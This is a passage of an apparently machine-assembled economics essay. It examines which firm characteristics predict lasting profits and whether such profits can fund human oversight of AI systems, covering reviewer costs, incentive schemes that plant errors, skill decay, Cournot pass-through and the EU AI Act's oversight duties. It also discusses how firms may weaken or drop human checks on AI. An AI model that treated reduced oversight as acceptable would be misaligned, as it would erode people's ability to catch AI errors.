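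Another possibility is that combining divisions averages out one-year noise such as write-offs. Suppose the lasting part of profit has a true λ of 0.7 and noise adds an equal amount of variation. The estimated λ for a single business is then 0.35. Now suppose a company has four divisions with separate noise but the same lasting part, perhaps because they share a brand. Most of the noise cancels out, and the estimate rises to 0.56. This is closer to the true value, but the company's profits are no better protected than the single business's. If the divisions' lasting parts are also independent, they average out as much as the noise does, and the estimate stays at 0.35.

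More evidence supports the finding that diversified firms earn less or have a lower market value. Managers may know less about their newer businesses. Diversification also smooths profits, but shareholders gain little from this because they can spread their own risk by buying shares in several companies.

Some of the relation may run the other way, since companies often diversify when their main business has stopped growing. Averaging also explains some of it. A company that earns 15% in one business and enters another that earns a normal 6% will report a return somewhere in between, even if both are well run. The kind of diversification also seems to matter. Gschwandtner and Hirsch cite a study of American food companies in which expansion into other food businesses was associated with higher firm value, while expansion outside food was not.

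### Industry effects last longer than company effects

A division's profit depends on its industry, the company that owns it and the division itself. A soap business may do well because soap is profitable, because its parent has good central research, or because it has the best soap. *How Much Does Industry Matter, Really?* attributed 19% of the variation in profit among businesses of listed US companies to industry, 4% to the corporate parent and 32% to the particular business.

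These percentages measure how much profits differ, not how long the differences last. *The Persistence of Shocks to Profitability* (McGahan and Porter, 1999) used data on a large sample of US companies from 1981 to 1994 and found that the effects of industry on profit lasted longer than those of either the corporate parent or the specific business.

A smaller effect that fades slowly can overtake a larger one that fades quickly. Suppose a business earns 6 points more than normal, 4 from its own advantage and 2 from its industry. Each year, it keeps half of what remains of its own advantage and 80% of what remains of the industry effect. After two years, 1 point remains from its own advantage and about 1.3 from its industry. After five years, about 0.1 remains from its own advantage and 0.7 from its industry.

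McGahan and Porter's result doesn't conflict with Bou and Satorra's finding that permanent profits vary more between firms than between industries. McGahan and Porter studied how fast changes fade, and a firm can also have a small permanent lead. But their result is discouraging for a diversified company that hopes to pay for human control with the advantages of a good head office, because the parent's effect is the smallest of the three and fades sooner than the industry's.

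### Mergers

Mergers make companies larger and often more diversified. Mueller concluded in *Profits in the Long Run* that combining businesses brings no gain but has an averaging effect, which lowers the profits of companies that were above the norm.

Suppose the norm is a 6% return on assets. A company with $1 billion of assets earns 12% and buys one with $500 million of assets that earns 6%. It pays in new shares, and neither business changes.

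| | Assets ($ million) | Profit ($ million) | Profit rate | Profit above the norm ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer alone | 1,000 | 120 | 12% | 60 |
| Merged, target bought for $500 million | 1,500 | 150 | 10% | 60 |
| Merged, target bought for $800 million | 1,800 | 150 | 8.3% | 42 |

At the lower price, the profit rate falls by 2 points, but the company's excess profit doesn't change. The company could afford human control as easily as before, except that it now has a second business to supervise. At the higher price, which the buyer records as an asset, some of the excess profit has gone to the target's former owners.

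Averaging the buyer's profits with those of the acquired firm moves its profit rate towards the norm even if it has lost no customers to competitors, and the standard equation counts this as convergence. In the chapter *Mergers and profitability* (1986), Mueller asks how far a firm in 1972 is still the firm that existed in 1950. For a company that has made many acquisitions, λ and p* describe a changing collection of businesses.

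Gschwandtner found the opposite for 1980–99. Companies that spent more on mergers, relative to their assets, had a higher λ and a higher p*, and so did companies whose assets grew faster. Both relations were highly significant in the regression that also included industry characteristics, but neither variable had a significant effect on λ or p* in the regression with firm characteristics alone. The positive effect on λ is hard to explain, since the volatile profits of heavy acquirers should lower the estimate.

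Reverse causation could easily produce the effect on p*, since a company that earns well above the norm for twenty years has the cash and the share price to buy others. Gschwandtner averaged merger spending over the same years from which she estimated λ and p*, so we can't tell from her data which came first. Asset growth is even more closely tied to past profit. A company that earns 12% on its assets and pays out 4% of assets in dividends grows by 8% a year without buying anyone, while one that earns 5% and pays out the same grows by 1%. The sample also leaves out any company that a bad acquisition ruined.

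Her explanation is that these buyers acquired young, profitable companies and improved their performance. If the targets earned more than the buyers, combining the two would have raised the buyers' average profit rates even without any improvement in performance, and her result would be compatible with Mueller's. Even so, a company can't necessarily buy lasting profits, because the owners of a profitable young company know what it earns and will usually ask a price that leaves the buyer with little more than a normal return.

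## How much the characteristics explain together

Suppose an investor knew all of these characteristics for a hundred large companies and wanted to pick the ones whose profits will fade most slowly. She would first need to know whether each characteristic predicts slower or faster fading.

### The signs side by side

In the table, + means that a higher level of the characteristic is associated with a higher λ or p*, − means that it is associated with a lower one, and 0 means no significant effect. "+ and −" means that results conflict between studies or periods.

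| Characteristic | λ | p* | Main conflict or gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market share | + | + and − | both US persistence studies measured it badly |
| Concentration | + or 0 | mostly 0 | unstable between periods |
| Legal entry rules | + | + or 0 | one study, nine years of data |
| Advertising in the industry | − or 0 | + and − | may help only market leaders |
| Research in the industry | + and − | 0 | patents may help market leaders |
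| The firm's own research | not tested | + | few firms reported their spending |
| Firm size | + and − | + or 0 | clearest among food companies |
| Diversification | not tested | not tested | evidence only on the level of profit |
| Mergers | + | + and − | past profit may pay for the mergers |
| The firm's sales growth | + and − | + or 0 | sign for λ depends on the method |
| Industry growth | + and − | − or 0 | sign for λ changes between periods |
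| Volatile profits | − or 0 | − or 0 | poor profits may cause the volatility |
| Exports from the industry | − or 0 | − | one sample of 92 firms |

Seven of the thirteen rows contain a direct contradiction. A sign also doesn't measure how accurately a characteristic sorts firms. To judge that accuracy, the investor needs to know how much of the variation between firms the characteristics explain together in one regression.

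### Explained variation in the four US periods

Gschwandtner had data on eight characteristics for all four of her periods: concentration, the number of firms, two measures of industry growth, market share, volatility, size, and sales growth. The table gives the share of variation they explain together, adjusted for the number of variables. The last column is the squared correlation between p* and a firm's average profit in the first three years.

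| Period | p*, eight characteristics | λ, eight characteristics | p*, early profit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–72 | 2% | 6% | 23% |
| 1960–80 | 16% | 16% | 32% |
| 1970–90 | 6% | 4% | 14% |
| 1980–99 | 23% | 14% | 7% |

In 1970–90, none of the eight characteristics was significant. In the first three periods, the investor would have done better using only three years of early profits than using the characteristics. This comparison somewhat overstates the predictive value of early profits, because those three years are part of the period used to estimate p*.

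If the characteristics explain 14% of the variation in λ, their predictions have a correlation of about 0.37 with it. With normally distributed values, about 62% of the firms predicted to be in the slower half are actually there, compared with 50% by chance. If the characteristics explain only 4% of the variation, the success rate is 56%. It is no better for the European food companies, where all the characteristics explained 3% or less. These rates apply to the firms that produced the estimates, so the investor should expect to do worse with new ones.

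### What the coefficients measure

These regressions also appear to predict the wrong quantity. Gschwandtner weights by the inverse of the standard error, which should mean multiplying both the estimate and the characteristics by that weight. Judging from her published numbers, she multiplied only the estimate. The regressions would then predict the estimate's t-value, which measures how clearly the estimate differs from zero, instead of the estimate itself.

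This can be checked because an ordinary regression with a constant fits the average firm exactly, so entering the average of every characteristic gives the average of the variable the regression explains. Gschwandtner published the necessary averages in her comparison of surviving companies with companies that left the market. The first column below applies them to the regressions on firm characteristics.

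| Regression | Result for the average firm | Mean of λ or p* | Mean t-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ, survivors | 2.77 | 0.34 | 2.78 |
| p*, survivors | 1.01 | 0.11 | 1.01 |
| λ, companies that left | 1.44 | 0.23 | 1.44 |
| p*, companies that left | −1.56 | −0.17 | −1.56 |

All four results match the mean t-value and are far from the mean of λ or p*. The four-period study seems to have the same problem. Its 1960–80 regression on firm characteristics predicts a λ of about 1.7 for the average firm, although every λ in the sample is below 1.

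The signs of the coefficients are still of some use, since a positive λ has a positive t-value, but their sizes are not. The coefficients describe changes in the t-value, which would explain why ten more points of CR4 appeared to raise λ by an impossible 2 in 1980–99. For the same reason, the advertising coefficients from that sample can't be converted into a percentage of the norm and compared with Mueller's. The percentages of explained variation also refer to t-values, so they are only a rough guide to λ and p*.

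For 1980–99, Gschwandtner also reports a much better fit. With advertising, research, trade and mergers added, the characteristics explain about 90% of the variation in both measures. This can't be right for λ. An estimate from twenty yearly figures has a standard error of about 0.22 when the true λ is near zero. Judging from her frequency table, the standard deviation of λ across firms was about 0.3, so roughly half of the variation was estimation error, which no characteristic should be able to explain. The fit is also suspicious because the industry characteristics alone explain about 10% of the variation, as do the firm characteristics alone. Perhaps many firms lacked the additional data, or a few extreme t-values dominated the regression.

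### Does the industry explain half of λ?

A researcher who doesn't know which industry characteristics matter can give every industry its own indicator, a variable that is 1 for firms in that industry and 0 for all others. Gschwandtner found that such indicators explained 1% of the variation in λ in 1950–72 and more than 50% in 1980–99. For p*, the share nearly doubled, from 21%. She concludes that industries have become steadily more important for persistence.

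The difficulty is that few firms shared an industry. She doesn't report the number of industries for 1980–99, but her 85 survivors belonged to 61 industries, so at least 37 of those industries contained only one survivor. An industry indicator that covers only one firm fits that firm perfectly and provides no information about the industry.

At the same ratio, the 92 firms of 1980–99 would have belonged to about 66 industries. Sorting the firms into 66 groups at random would explain about 71% of the variation. Her figures are presumably adjusted for this, because an unadjusted 1% would be almost impossible with so many groups. After the adjustment, chance results average zero but still vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points. If industry had no effect, an adjusted figure above 50% would occur in about one in a hundred samples. Four periods and two measures gave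 eight opportunities for such a figure, so the probability of at least one is about one in thirteen.

Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, though not an extremely unlikely one. Estimation error makes the figure harder to believe. If about half of the variation in λ was error, industry could explain the other half only by accounting for every real difference in λ between firms.

Studies of the level of profit have the same weakness. Stavropoulos, Burger and Skuras (2015), in *Data Sparseness and Variance in Accounting Profitability*, compared 119 estimates of how much industry matters. Estimates based on fewer than five firms per industry were about 6.5 percentage points higher than those based on more than ten, a large difference when the average estimate was 8.9%. They then reproduced the problem with data on 289,187 French firms, where the combination of industry and region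 explained 1% of the variation in profit across all the firms but appeared to explain 11% in a random 1% of them.

*How Much Do Industry, Corporation, and Business Matter, Really?* (Vanneste, 2017) simulated profits in which industry and the individual business mattered equally. With only two businesses per industry, industry seemed to explain 51% of the variation and the business 19%. The paper then pooled 18 real samples, using a measure that depends much less on the number of firms per industry. Industry accounted for 8% of the variation in profit, the corporate parent for 14% and the individual business for 36%. *How Much Does Industry Matter, Really?* had attributed 19% to industry and 4% to the parent, so industry matters less than that paper suggested and the parent matters more. These percentages don't measure the persistence of profits, but they make it doubtful that industry explains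 half of either the variation or the persistence.

### Industry growth

Growth can affect persistence in either direction. When demand grows quickly, firms can increase their sales without cutting prices, so high profits may last. But established firms also find it harder to hold their market share and to keep each other from competing on price.

In Gschwandtner's samples, the effect of growth in the number of firms on λ changed from positive in 1960–80 to negative in 1980–99. The two estimates differ by about 2.6 standard errors, so the reversal is probably more than noise, even though neither estimate is quite significant at the 5% level. An investor who relied on the 1960–80 result would have picked the wrong industries in 1980–99. Gschwandtner attributes the positive effect to firms in growing industries avoiding price competition, and the negative effect to stronger competition in those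 industries. Both explanations are plausible, but she didn't test either.

The result for growth also depends on how growth is measured. In 1960–80, growth in the value of an industry's shipments had the opposite sign to growth in its number of firms, but was not significant. Among firms that survived the whole half-century, λ was clearly higher in industries where the number of firms had grown, which agrees with Kambhampati's finding for India. By contrast, Hirsch found that growth in a European food-processing sector reduced persistence.

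### Volatile profits

Gschwandtner found that firms whose profits varied more from year to year had a lower p* in both 1960–80 and 1980–99. This is the opposite of what we would expect, because investors usually demand a higher return from a riskier business. In 1960–80 these firms also had a lower λ, though this result was only close to significant. Gschwandtner and Hirsch report that risk also reduces persistence among European food companies.

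Her explanation is that many companies swing between profit and loss before they leave the market. In that case, poor profits cause the volatility. If a company earns 5% a year for fifteen years and then loses 5% a year for five, its average profit rate falls to 2.5% and the standard deviation rises from zero to 4.3 points. A regression would associate high risk with low profit, although the company may never have chosen a risky strategy. Managers of a failing firm may also take bigger gambles because they have little left to lose.

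Mergers also add to volatility. In 1980–99, asset growth and spending on mergers together explained more than 18% of the differences in volatility between firms. Part of the relation between volatility and p* may also come from the t-values, because large swings make p* less precise and so shrink the t-value of a positive p* even if p* is unchanged.

Profit volatility is negatively related to λ. The most likely reason is one-year noise, such as write-offs, which raises volatility and lowers the estimated λ. Slow convergence alone should have the opposite effect and make profits more volatile, because new shocks arrive before old ones have faded. With shocks of equal size, the standard deviation of profits is two-thirds higher at a λ of 0.8 than at zero.

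### Survivors and companies that left

The investor also doesn't know which of her hundred companies will still exist at the end. Gschwandtner's comparison shows how much this matters.

| | 85 survivors | 72 companies that left |
|---|---|---|
| Mean λ | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| λ significantly different from zero | 66% | 36% |
| p* significantly above zero | 26% | 12.5% |
| p* significantly below zero | 13% | 37.5% |
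| Least profitable third: start and p* | −30% and −14% | −37% and −41% |

The least profitable survivors recovered about half of their gap to the norm. The least profitable companies that left didn't recover at all, so their low profits were persistent.

The difference in λ is less certain because here, too, Gschwandtner kept only series that passed a test for stationarity. A series of fifty yearly figures passes such a test with an estimated λ of up to roughly 0.7, but a series of twenty passes only if the estimate is below about 0.4. Companies that left have shorter series, some of only ten years, so the test removed more of their slow convergers. After she dropped survivors with extreme values, about 60% of the rest passed, compared with fewer than 30% of the companies that left. However, she reports that results for all 187 original survivors were not substantially different.

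Among survivors, industry characteristics explained about 10% of the variation in λ and none in p*. Among companies that left, industry characteristics explained neither, while firm characteristics, mainly size, explained about 15% of the variation in p*. Larger companies in this group also had a higher λ, but this may be another effect of the t-values. A company that lasted thirty years has a higher t-value than one that lasted ten with the same λ, and larger companies may have lasted longer.

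### What surveys of the literature add

Hirsch (2018), in *Successful in the Long Run*, combined persistence estimates from 36 papers in a meta-regression, a regression in which each observation is a published result. On average, the estimates showed moderate persistence. But they varied more than they should have, which suggests that statistically significant results were more likely to be published. This selection mainly favoured results that showed persistence, so the typical published λ is probably too high.

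Differences in statistical method, period, and whether the country was developed or developing accounted for much of the disagreement between papers. The investor therefore can't take a λ of 0.5 from one study and 0.2 from another as evidence that the first group of firms is better protected. Findings also differ on how countries rank. Eklund and Lappi, in *Persistence of profits in the EU*, compared about 4,700 firms in 18 countries and found some of the lowest persistence in the UK. Yet among food companies in five European countries, the UK had the highest average λ.

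The level of profit is easier to predict than its persistence. *Determinants of Financial Performance* (Capon, Farley and Hoenig, 1990) reviewed 320 studies published between 1921 and 1987 and counted how often each characteristic was positively or negatively related to financial performance.

| Characteristic | Positive results | Negative results | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | 614 | 86 | 88% |
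| Growth in sales or assets | 925 | 144 | 87% |
| Industry entry barriers | 89 | 13 | 87% |
| Market share | 317 | 75 | 81% |
| Concentration | 779 | 353 | 69% |
| Research and development | 159 | 77 | 67% |
| Size | 415 | 382 | 52% |
| Diversification | 107 | 174 | 38% |

These counts are much more one-sided than the signs for λ and p*. Advertising has the highest share of positive results, although no study has shown convincingly that it slows convergence. Size is one of the better candidates for predicting persistence, but it has almost no relation to the level of performance. Capon and colleagues also found little sign that the relations with performance had changed over time, while the predictors of persistence differ from one twenty-year period to the next.

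A count of signs doesn't account for the size or quality of each result, and a single study could contribute dozens of results. The 1,132 results on concentration come from 99 studies, many of which looked at whole industries and had no data on individual firms' market shares. So the count can't show whether concentration or market share is responsible.

### Predictors that are also results

Past profit can pay for mergers and research, and it partly causes most of the other characteristics too. A company that earns well above the norm can afford to undercut rivals to gain market share. It also has less reason to restructure, so its profits stay steadier. Even concentration can result from profit if the most successful firms outgrow the rest.

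The timing problem with Gschwandtner's merger data applies to all her characteristics, since she averages each over the whole period. Measuring them at the start of the period would help, but a firm that is large in 1950 may be large because it was profitable in the 1940s. It would be better to compare firms that had equal profits in the 1940s but differed in size in 1950. Evidence from a change that firms didn't choose, such as a new law that suddenly opened some industries to newcomers and left others closed, would be more convincing still.

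Capon and colleagues complained in 1990 that few studies followed firms as they developed, which limited what anyone could say about causes. They told managers that a high market share helps, but that there was no clear evidence on whether trying to gain share is a good idea.

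## When a lasting profit can pay for human control

An investor who could predict exactly which firms will stay profitable would still need to know three things to judge which of them could afford human control: what the control costs, how much of that cost customers end up paying, and whether the people who run the firm want to spend the money.

### What human control costs

Keeping humans in control has three costs. The firm pays people to approve and check what its AI systems do, and other work waits while they do it. The firm also gives up the savings from automating tasks that it reserves for people, either because nobody could check a machine's work on them or because the staff need the practice.

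Suppose a company has $1 billion of assets and earns 9% on them before paying for human control, when the norm is 5%. Its abnormal profit is 4 points, or $40 million a year. Each year it spends $100,000 on each of 60 reviewers, loses $1 million to delays and forgoes $3 million of savings. Ignoring tax, human control costs it $10 million a year, or 1 point of its return on assets, so it still earns 3 points more than the norm. A rival of the same size that earned 5% would fall to 4% if it bore the same costs.

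Paying reviewers may not be enough to give a firm much control. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write that AI agents produce plans and intermediate results faster than users can meaningfully review them, and that people who must approve one request after another stop paying attention. They recommend teaching reviewers to notice their own fatigue, rotating them, and maintaining their skill in the underlying work, all of which takes paid time. Closer attention also slows people down. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that better incentives improved the joint results of people and AI but increased mental load, so people completed fewer tasks.

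A firm that keeps a person on a task forgoes the saving from automating it, which *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) defines as s = w − c, where w is the wage for the task and c is the cost of the AI. Since c can't be negative, the saving can't exceed the wage. If a person costs $40 per task and the AI costs $12, the firm forgoes $28 by keeping the person, and it would forgo $40 if the AI were free.

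The number of tasks has no such limit. Keeping people on 10,000 of these tasks costs $280,000 a year in forgone savings. If AI becomes able to do 200,000 of the firm's tasks at the same price, keeping people on them all costs $5.6 million. The limit per task also assumes that a person and the AI produce the same output. If the AI finishes in a minute what takes a person a day, the firm may also lose sales, which can be worth more than the wage.

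Fitting AI into a firm's work also costs money, and in this model each further task costs more to automate than the last. A firm that stops slightly short of the most profitable share of automation therefore loses very little. Let k be how fast the cost of automating one more task rises with the share already automated, and d the firm's distance from the most profitable share. The profit equation then implies a loss of kd²/2 for each of the firm's tasks. With s = $28 and k = $40, and ignoring any effect on demand, the most profitable share is 70%. A firm with 10,000 tasks loses $2,000 a year if it automates 60% of them, $24,500 if it automates 35%, and $98,000 if it automates none. But if better tools bring k down to zero, the firm loses the full $28 on every task it does not automate.

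### Why the cost rises as AI errs less often

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School found in 2025 that more reliable AI makes human oversight more expensive. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that checking output that is almost always right takes effort and yields little, so the firm has to pay people more to stay vigilant.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proved a general version. In its model, the AI is wrong with probability p, and a reviewer can either submit its answer unchanged or make an effort to check it. The firm can't observe the effort, only whether the final answer is correct. Suppose careful checking takes $2 worth of the reviewer's effort per answer and catches every error. A bonus for each correct answer rewards checking only when the AI was wrong, so the bonus must be at least $2/p. That is $20 per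 answer if the AI errs 10% of the time, $200 at 1% and $2,000 at 0.1%. The firm pays the bonus on every correct answer, though nearly all of them would have been correct without checking.

More complicated schemes, such as a bonus for a perfect month, might cost less. But Yin and colleagues show that pay based only on accuracy must still grow without limit as errors become rarer. For reviewers who value every extra dollar equally, their lower bound on pay triples when the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, while the simple bonus grows a hundredfold.

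Real costs probably rise more slowly than the simple bonus does. The model assumes that reviewers check only if it pays them to, but many people also check because they take some pride in their work or fear losing their job. The model also rules out fines. A $2,000 fine for a missed error would be a cheap incentive, because a careful reviewer would never have to pay it, but few people would accept a job on those terms.

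Yin and colleagues propose planting errors, which is cheaper. If the firm makes the AI give a wrong answer in 5% of cases and pays a reviewer $40 for each planted error she corrects, checking earns her an average of $2 per answer, however reliable the AI is. She must not be able to tell the planted errors from real ones. That is much easier to arrange for image labelling than for an agent that spends a day rebuilding a company's software, where a convincing fake failure would be expensive to make.

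People also need enough skill to notice an error. In the model of *The Institutional Window* (2026), they gain skill by dealing with cases where the AI fails and lose it when the AI does the work. To keep their skill from declining, they must stay actively engaged in at least this share of cases:

h = γ/(φπ + γ)

Here π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how much a failure teaches, and γ is how fast unused skill fades. The table sets φ at 1 and γ at 0.1. Its last column assumes that checking a correct answer teaches a fifth as much as dealing with a failure.

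| AI failure rate | Share of cases, if only failures teach | Share of cases, if correct answers teach a little |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 26% |
| 1% | 91% | 32% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 33% |

For radiology, the paper puts the required share above nine cases in ten. It argues that the problem persists unless people learn exactly as much from checking a correct answer as from dealing with a failure. That is true, since the share rises in both columns, but a firm could tolerate 33% far more easily than 99%. The cost therefore depends on how much people learn from checking correct answers. The paper cites a 2023 experiment in which inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. This result is a good reason to doubt how well inexperienced readers check, but it doesn't measure what they learn.

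A firm can also limit the cost by checking selectively. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that the best policy automates cases where the AI is confident and gives people the uncertain ones. This gets accurate answers cheaply, but it gives less control because nobody checks the cases in which the AI is confident and wrong.

### Four premises

The idea that a firm can pay for human control out of a lasting profit depends on four premises:

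1. The firm has a characteristic that predicts lasting profit above the norm.
2. The firm can meet the cost from that profit or pass it on to customers.
3. Paying the cost doesn't weaken the characteristic.
4. The people who run the firm choose to pay.

The evidence for the first premise is weak because the characteristics explain little of the variation in either λ or p*. A firm planning its own budget can instead use its own profit record, which usually predicts better. But that record comes from a time when its rivals could not replace most of their staff. If that changes, a brand may protect profits just as well as before, while an advantage in labour costs may disappear. A firm cannot use twentieth-century estimates to distinguish between these two kinds of advantage.

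### Why λ is the wrong guide

When keeping humans in control is a permanent cost for a firm, a high λ, meaning that profits return slowly to the norm, is either irrelevant or harmful, although it sounds like the protection the firm needs.

Suppose a firm has p* = 4 and λ = 0.7, and human control costs it 1 point every year. If the cost lowers the firm's long-run level directly, p* falls to 3. If each year's cost instead acts like a new loss in the standard equation, 70% of it carries over to the next year, 49% to the year after, and so on. The current and carried-over losses eventually add up to 1/(1 − 0.7) ≈ 3.3 points a year, and p* falls to about 0.7.

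| λ | p* if the cost only lowers the long-run level | p* if each year's cost carries over |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 3.0 | −1.0 |

The middle column is more accurate for reviewers' salaries, because this year's salary doesn't reduce next year's profit. Human control does lower later profits if it causes lasting damage, for example when customers who dislike the delays leave for good, or when the firm cuts its research to pay for the control. A high λ then makes the damage last longer.

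A high λ gives a firm with temporarily high profit more time to pay for human control. If a firm starts 10 points above the norm with p* = 0 and λ = 0.7, its abnormal profit stays above 1 point for the next six years, enough to cover a cost of 1 point a year. With λ = 0.2, it could cover that cost for only one year. A firm that starts at the norm has no abnormal profit to pay with, whatever its λ. It earns 1 point less than the norm every year, or eventually 3.3 points less if the cost carries over at a λ of 0.7.

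Badia, Melumad and Nissim (2013) found that in US manufacturing industries from 1959 to 2008, about 57 cents of each dollar that an industry gained or lost through labour costs reversed the next year. Concentration made no significant difference. This suggests that if an entire industry had to spend 1 point of profit on human control, its profit would still be only about 0.4 points lower a year later. The true figure may be higher, because some of the measured reversals may have come from labour costs returning towards their earlier levels, which wouldn't happen with a permanent requirement for human control.

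Whole industries shared these changes, so they don't show what happens to one firm that takes on a cost alone. They do suggest what might happen if its rivals dropped human control together. The rivals would lose more than half of their gain within a year, probably in large part through lower prices, and the firm that kept its reviewers would have to match those prices.

### Who ends up paying

Pass-through is the part of a cost increase that a firm recovers by raising its prices. It depends mostly on whether rivals bear the same cost. When many firms sell an identical product and each can expand output at a constant unit cost, a cost they all share raises the price by the full amount. A firm that bears the cost alone recovers nothing, because its customers can buy elsewhere.

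With only a few firms, the result lies in between. In the standard model by the nineteenth-century economist Augustin Cournot, each firm chooses how much to produce, given what the others produce. If demand is a straight line, a firm earns most when the gap between the price and its own unit cost is proportional to its output. Adding up this condition over all n firms gives

price = (a + sum of the firms' unit costs)/(n + 1)

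where a is the price at which nobody buys. If one firm's unit cost rises by $1, the price rises by 1/(n + 1) dollars. If every firm's cost rises by $1, the price rises by n/(n + 1) dollars. With four firms, a firm acting alone recovers 20 cents of each dollar, while an industry acting together recovers 80.

Suppose a is $100, each extra dollar on the price reduces sales by one unit, and the four firms have unit costs of $40.

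| Situation | Price | This firm's profit | This firm's market share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four have a cost of $40 | $52 | $144 | 25% |
| All four pay $5 more for human control | $56 | $121 | 25% |
| Only this firm pays $5 more | $53 | $64 | 17% |
| The other three save $5 by dropping human control | $49 | $81 | 18% |

A $5 cost reduces the firm's profit by 16% if its rivals bear it too, and by 56% if the firm bears it alone. In the last row, the firm's own costs don't change, but it still loses 44% of its profit because its rivals can now sell for less. This loss may take some time to arrive, since *Downward nominal price rigidity and earnings quality* notes that prices tend to fall more slowly than they rise when costs change.

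A firm that bears the cost alone recovers more of it when it has few competitors, with a third recovered in a market of two firms and only a tenth in a market of nine. If the whole industry bears the cost, the share recovered rises with the number of firms, from two thirds with two firms to 90% with nine. These fractions assume that demand is a straight line. With some other demand curves, an industry can recover more than the whole cost.

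Oil refining offers a test of whether firms pass on their own costs differently from shared ones. US oil production nearly doubled between 2005 and 2015 under an export ban, so American crude became much cheaper than crude elsewhere. According to NBER's *Fracking, Oil Prices, and the Pass-Through of Input Costs*, some refiners' costs fell more than others'. Muehlegger and Sweeney (2022), in *Pass-Through of Own and Rival Cost Shocks*, used this variation to separate cost changes that affected one firm, one region or the whole industry. Their pass-through estimates for the three range from near zero to the full amount, a wide spread, as the theory predicts.

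Fuel from one refinery is much like fuel from another, so a refinery with a cost its rivals don't have is close to the worst case for recovering that cost. A hospital or an accounting firm whose clients want a person to check the work could probably recover more of such a cost.

### A legal duty to keep people in control

A law can make all of a firm's rivals bear a cost that the firm would otherwise bear alone. The European Union's AI Act does this for systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, these include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates borrowers, and safety components in transport or robot-assisted surgery. Most AI systems fall outside this category.

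The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can monitor them, override their output and halt them with a stop button or something similar. Under the Commission's *Article 26*, firms that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties don't apply yet because an amending law postponed them. That law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready.

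Even then, the duty will only partly equalize costs. Oversight must be proportionate to the risk, and firms remain free to organize their own staff. The Act sets a minimum number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other uses, one bank could hire fifty trained reviewers while a competitor complies with five. The first bank could expect to pass on roughly the cost of five reviewers, which both banks bear, but it would have to pay for most of the other forty-five itself.

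### Does paying weaken the advantage?

In the Cournot example, the market share of the only firm that pays for human control falls from 25% to 17%. If the firm's high profit depended on that share, paying for control reduces the profit that funds it. Delays from human control could do similar harm to a company whose profit depends on being first with new products.

The firm could avoid losing share by accepting a lower margin. If it convinced its rivals that it would keep producing as much as before, they would have no reason to expand. The price would stay at $52, the firm would keep its 25% of the market, and its profit would be $84 instead of $64. This commitment is hard to make believable because, as long as its rivals hold their output, the firm can raise its profit to about $90 by producing less. If they expect it to do so, they will expand.

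A patent or licence is safer than market share in this respect, because it remains valid however much the firm spends on reviewers. Human control might even add to an advantage if it prevents a failure that would ruin a trusted brand, or if it leaves the firm with staff who can still do the work when the AI can't.

### Would the people in charge choose to pay?

High profit lets managers pay for human control but gives them no reason to. In the Cournot example, a firm whose three rivals all keep human control raises its profit from $121 to $225 by dropping its own. If the rivals have already dropped theirs, its profit rises from $64 to $144 when it does the same.

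Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reach a similar result for automation in general. In their model, each firm gets the whole saving from replacing workers but bears only part of the resulting fall in demand, because the workers it dismisses were also its rivals' customers. Firms therefore automate more than is best for them as a group. This excess grows with the number of competitors, and no voluntary agreement to hold back would last, because each firm gains by breaking it whatever the others do. The result is theoretical, and the harm in the model comes from lost spending, not lost human control. But the reasoning about agreements also applies to human control wherever a firm earns more by dropping it.

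Bastani and Cachon add that managers may give up oversight even when people and AI together would produce the best result, because motivating the people costs too much. Wharton lists two other alternatives, delaying advanced AI or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people alert. The law professor Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, thinks owners could eventually hand even the broad supervision of automated operations to machines.

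Managers have some selfish reasons to pay for human control. If an AI system makes one error in a thousand answers and each error costs the firm $5,000, errors cost $5 per answer on average. Checking that catches every error for $2 per answer saves the firm money, so even a firm with no excess profit should do it. A lasting profit has to cover only the control that doesn't pay for itself, such as protection against harm to people outside the firm.

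Costly voluntary practices can survive competition. Caroline Flammer (2015) studied large cuts in US import tariffs between 1992 and 2005, which exposed some American manufacturers to more foreign competition. Those companies put more effort into social responsibility, and she concludes that they did so to set themselves apart from foreign rivals. Because the companies didn't choose the tariff cuts, the study is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of competitive and concentrated industries.

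The result may not extend to human control. Customers can read about a factory's environmental record or its donations, but they can't easily tell whether a reviewer read what she approved. A firm that wants only the reputation could keep the reviewers but stop paying for the time they need to read carefully. Managers who want careful review would have to justify, every year, an expense with no visible result, unless an owner with most of the votes, such as a founder, backs them.

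## Which characteristics would protect firms that keep humans in control

A characteristic can help a firm keep humans in control by bringing profit that the firm is free to spend, or by helping it recover the cost of human control from its customers. The help lasts only if AI doesn't weaken the characteristic.

The table's answers about profit are based on the studies of profitability and persistence. The other two columns are mostly inference, because nearly all of those studies use data from before companies could hand whole jobs to AI systems.

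| Characteristic | Profit to spend? | Helps recover the cost? | Does AI weaken it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal entry barriers | some, shared by all licensed firms | yes, if licensed rivals bear the cost too | little, unless customers can go outside the industry |
| Brand valued for human involvement | probably | yes, from customers who want it | unclear |
| Ordinary advertising | mainly for market leaders | a little | unclear |
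| Patents | mainly for market leaders | some | yes, if rivals find substitutes faster |
| Research spending | a little | no | probably |
| Market share | yes, on the better data | a little | probably |
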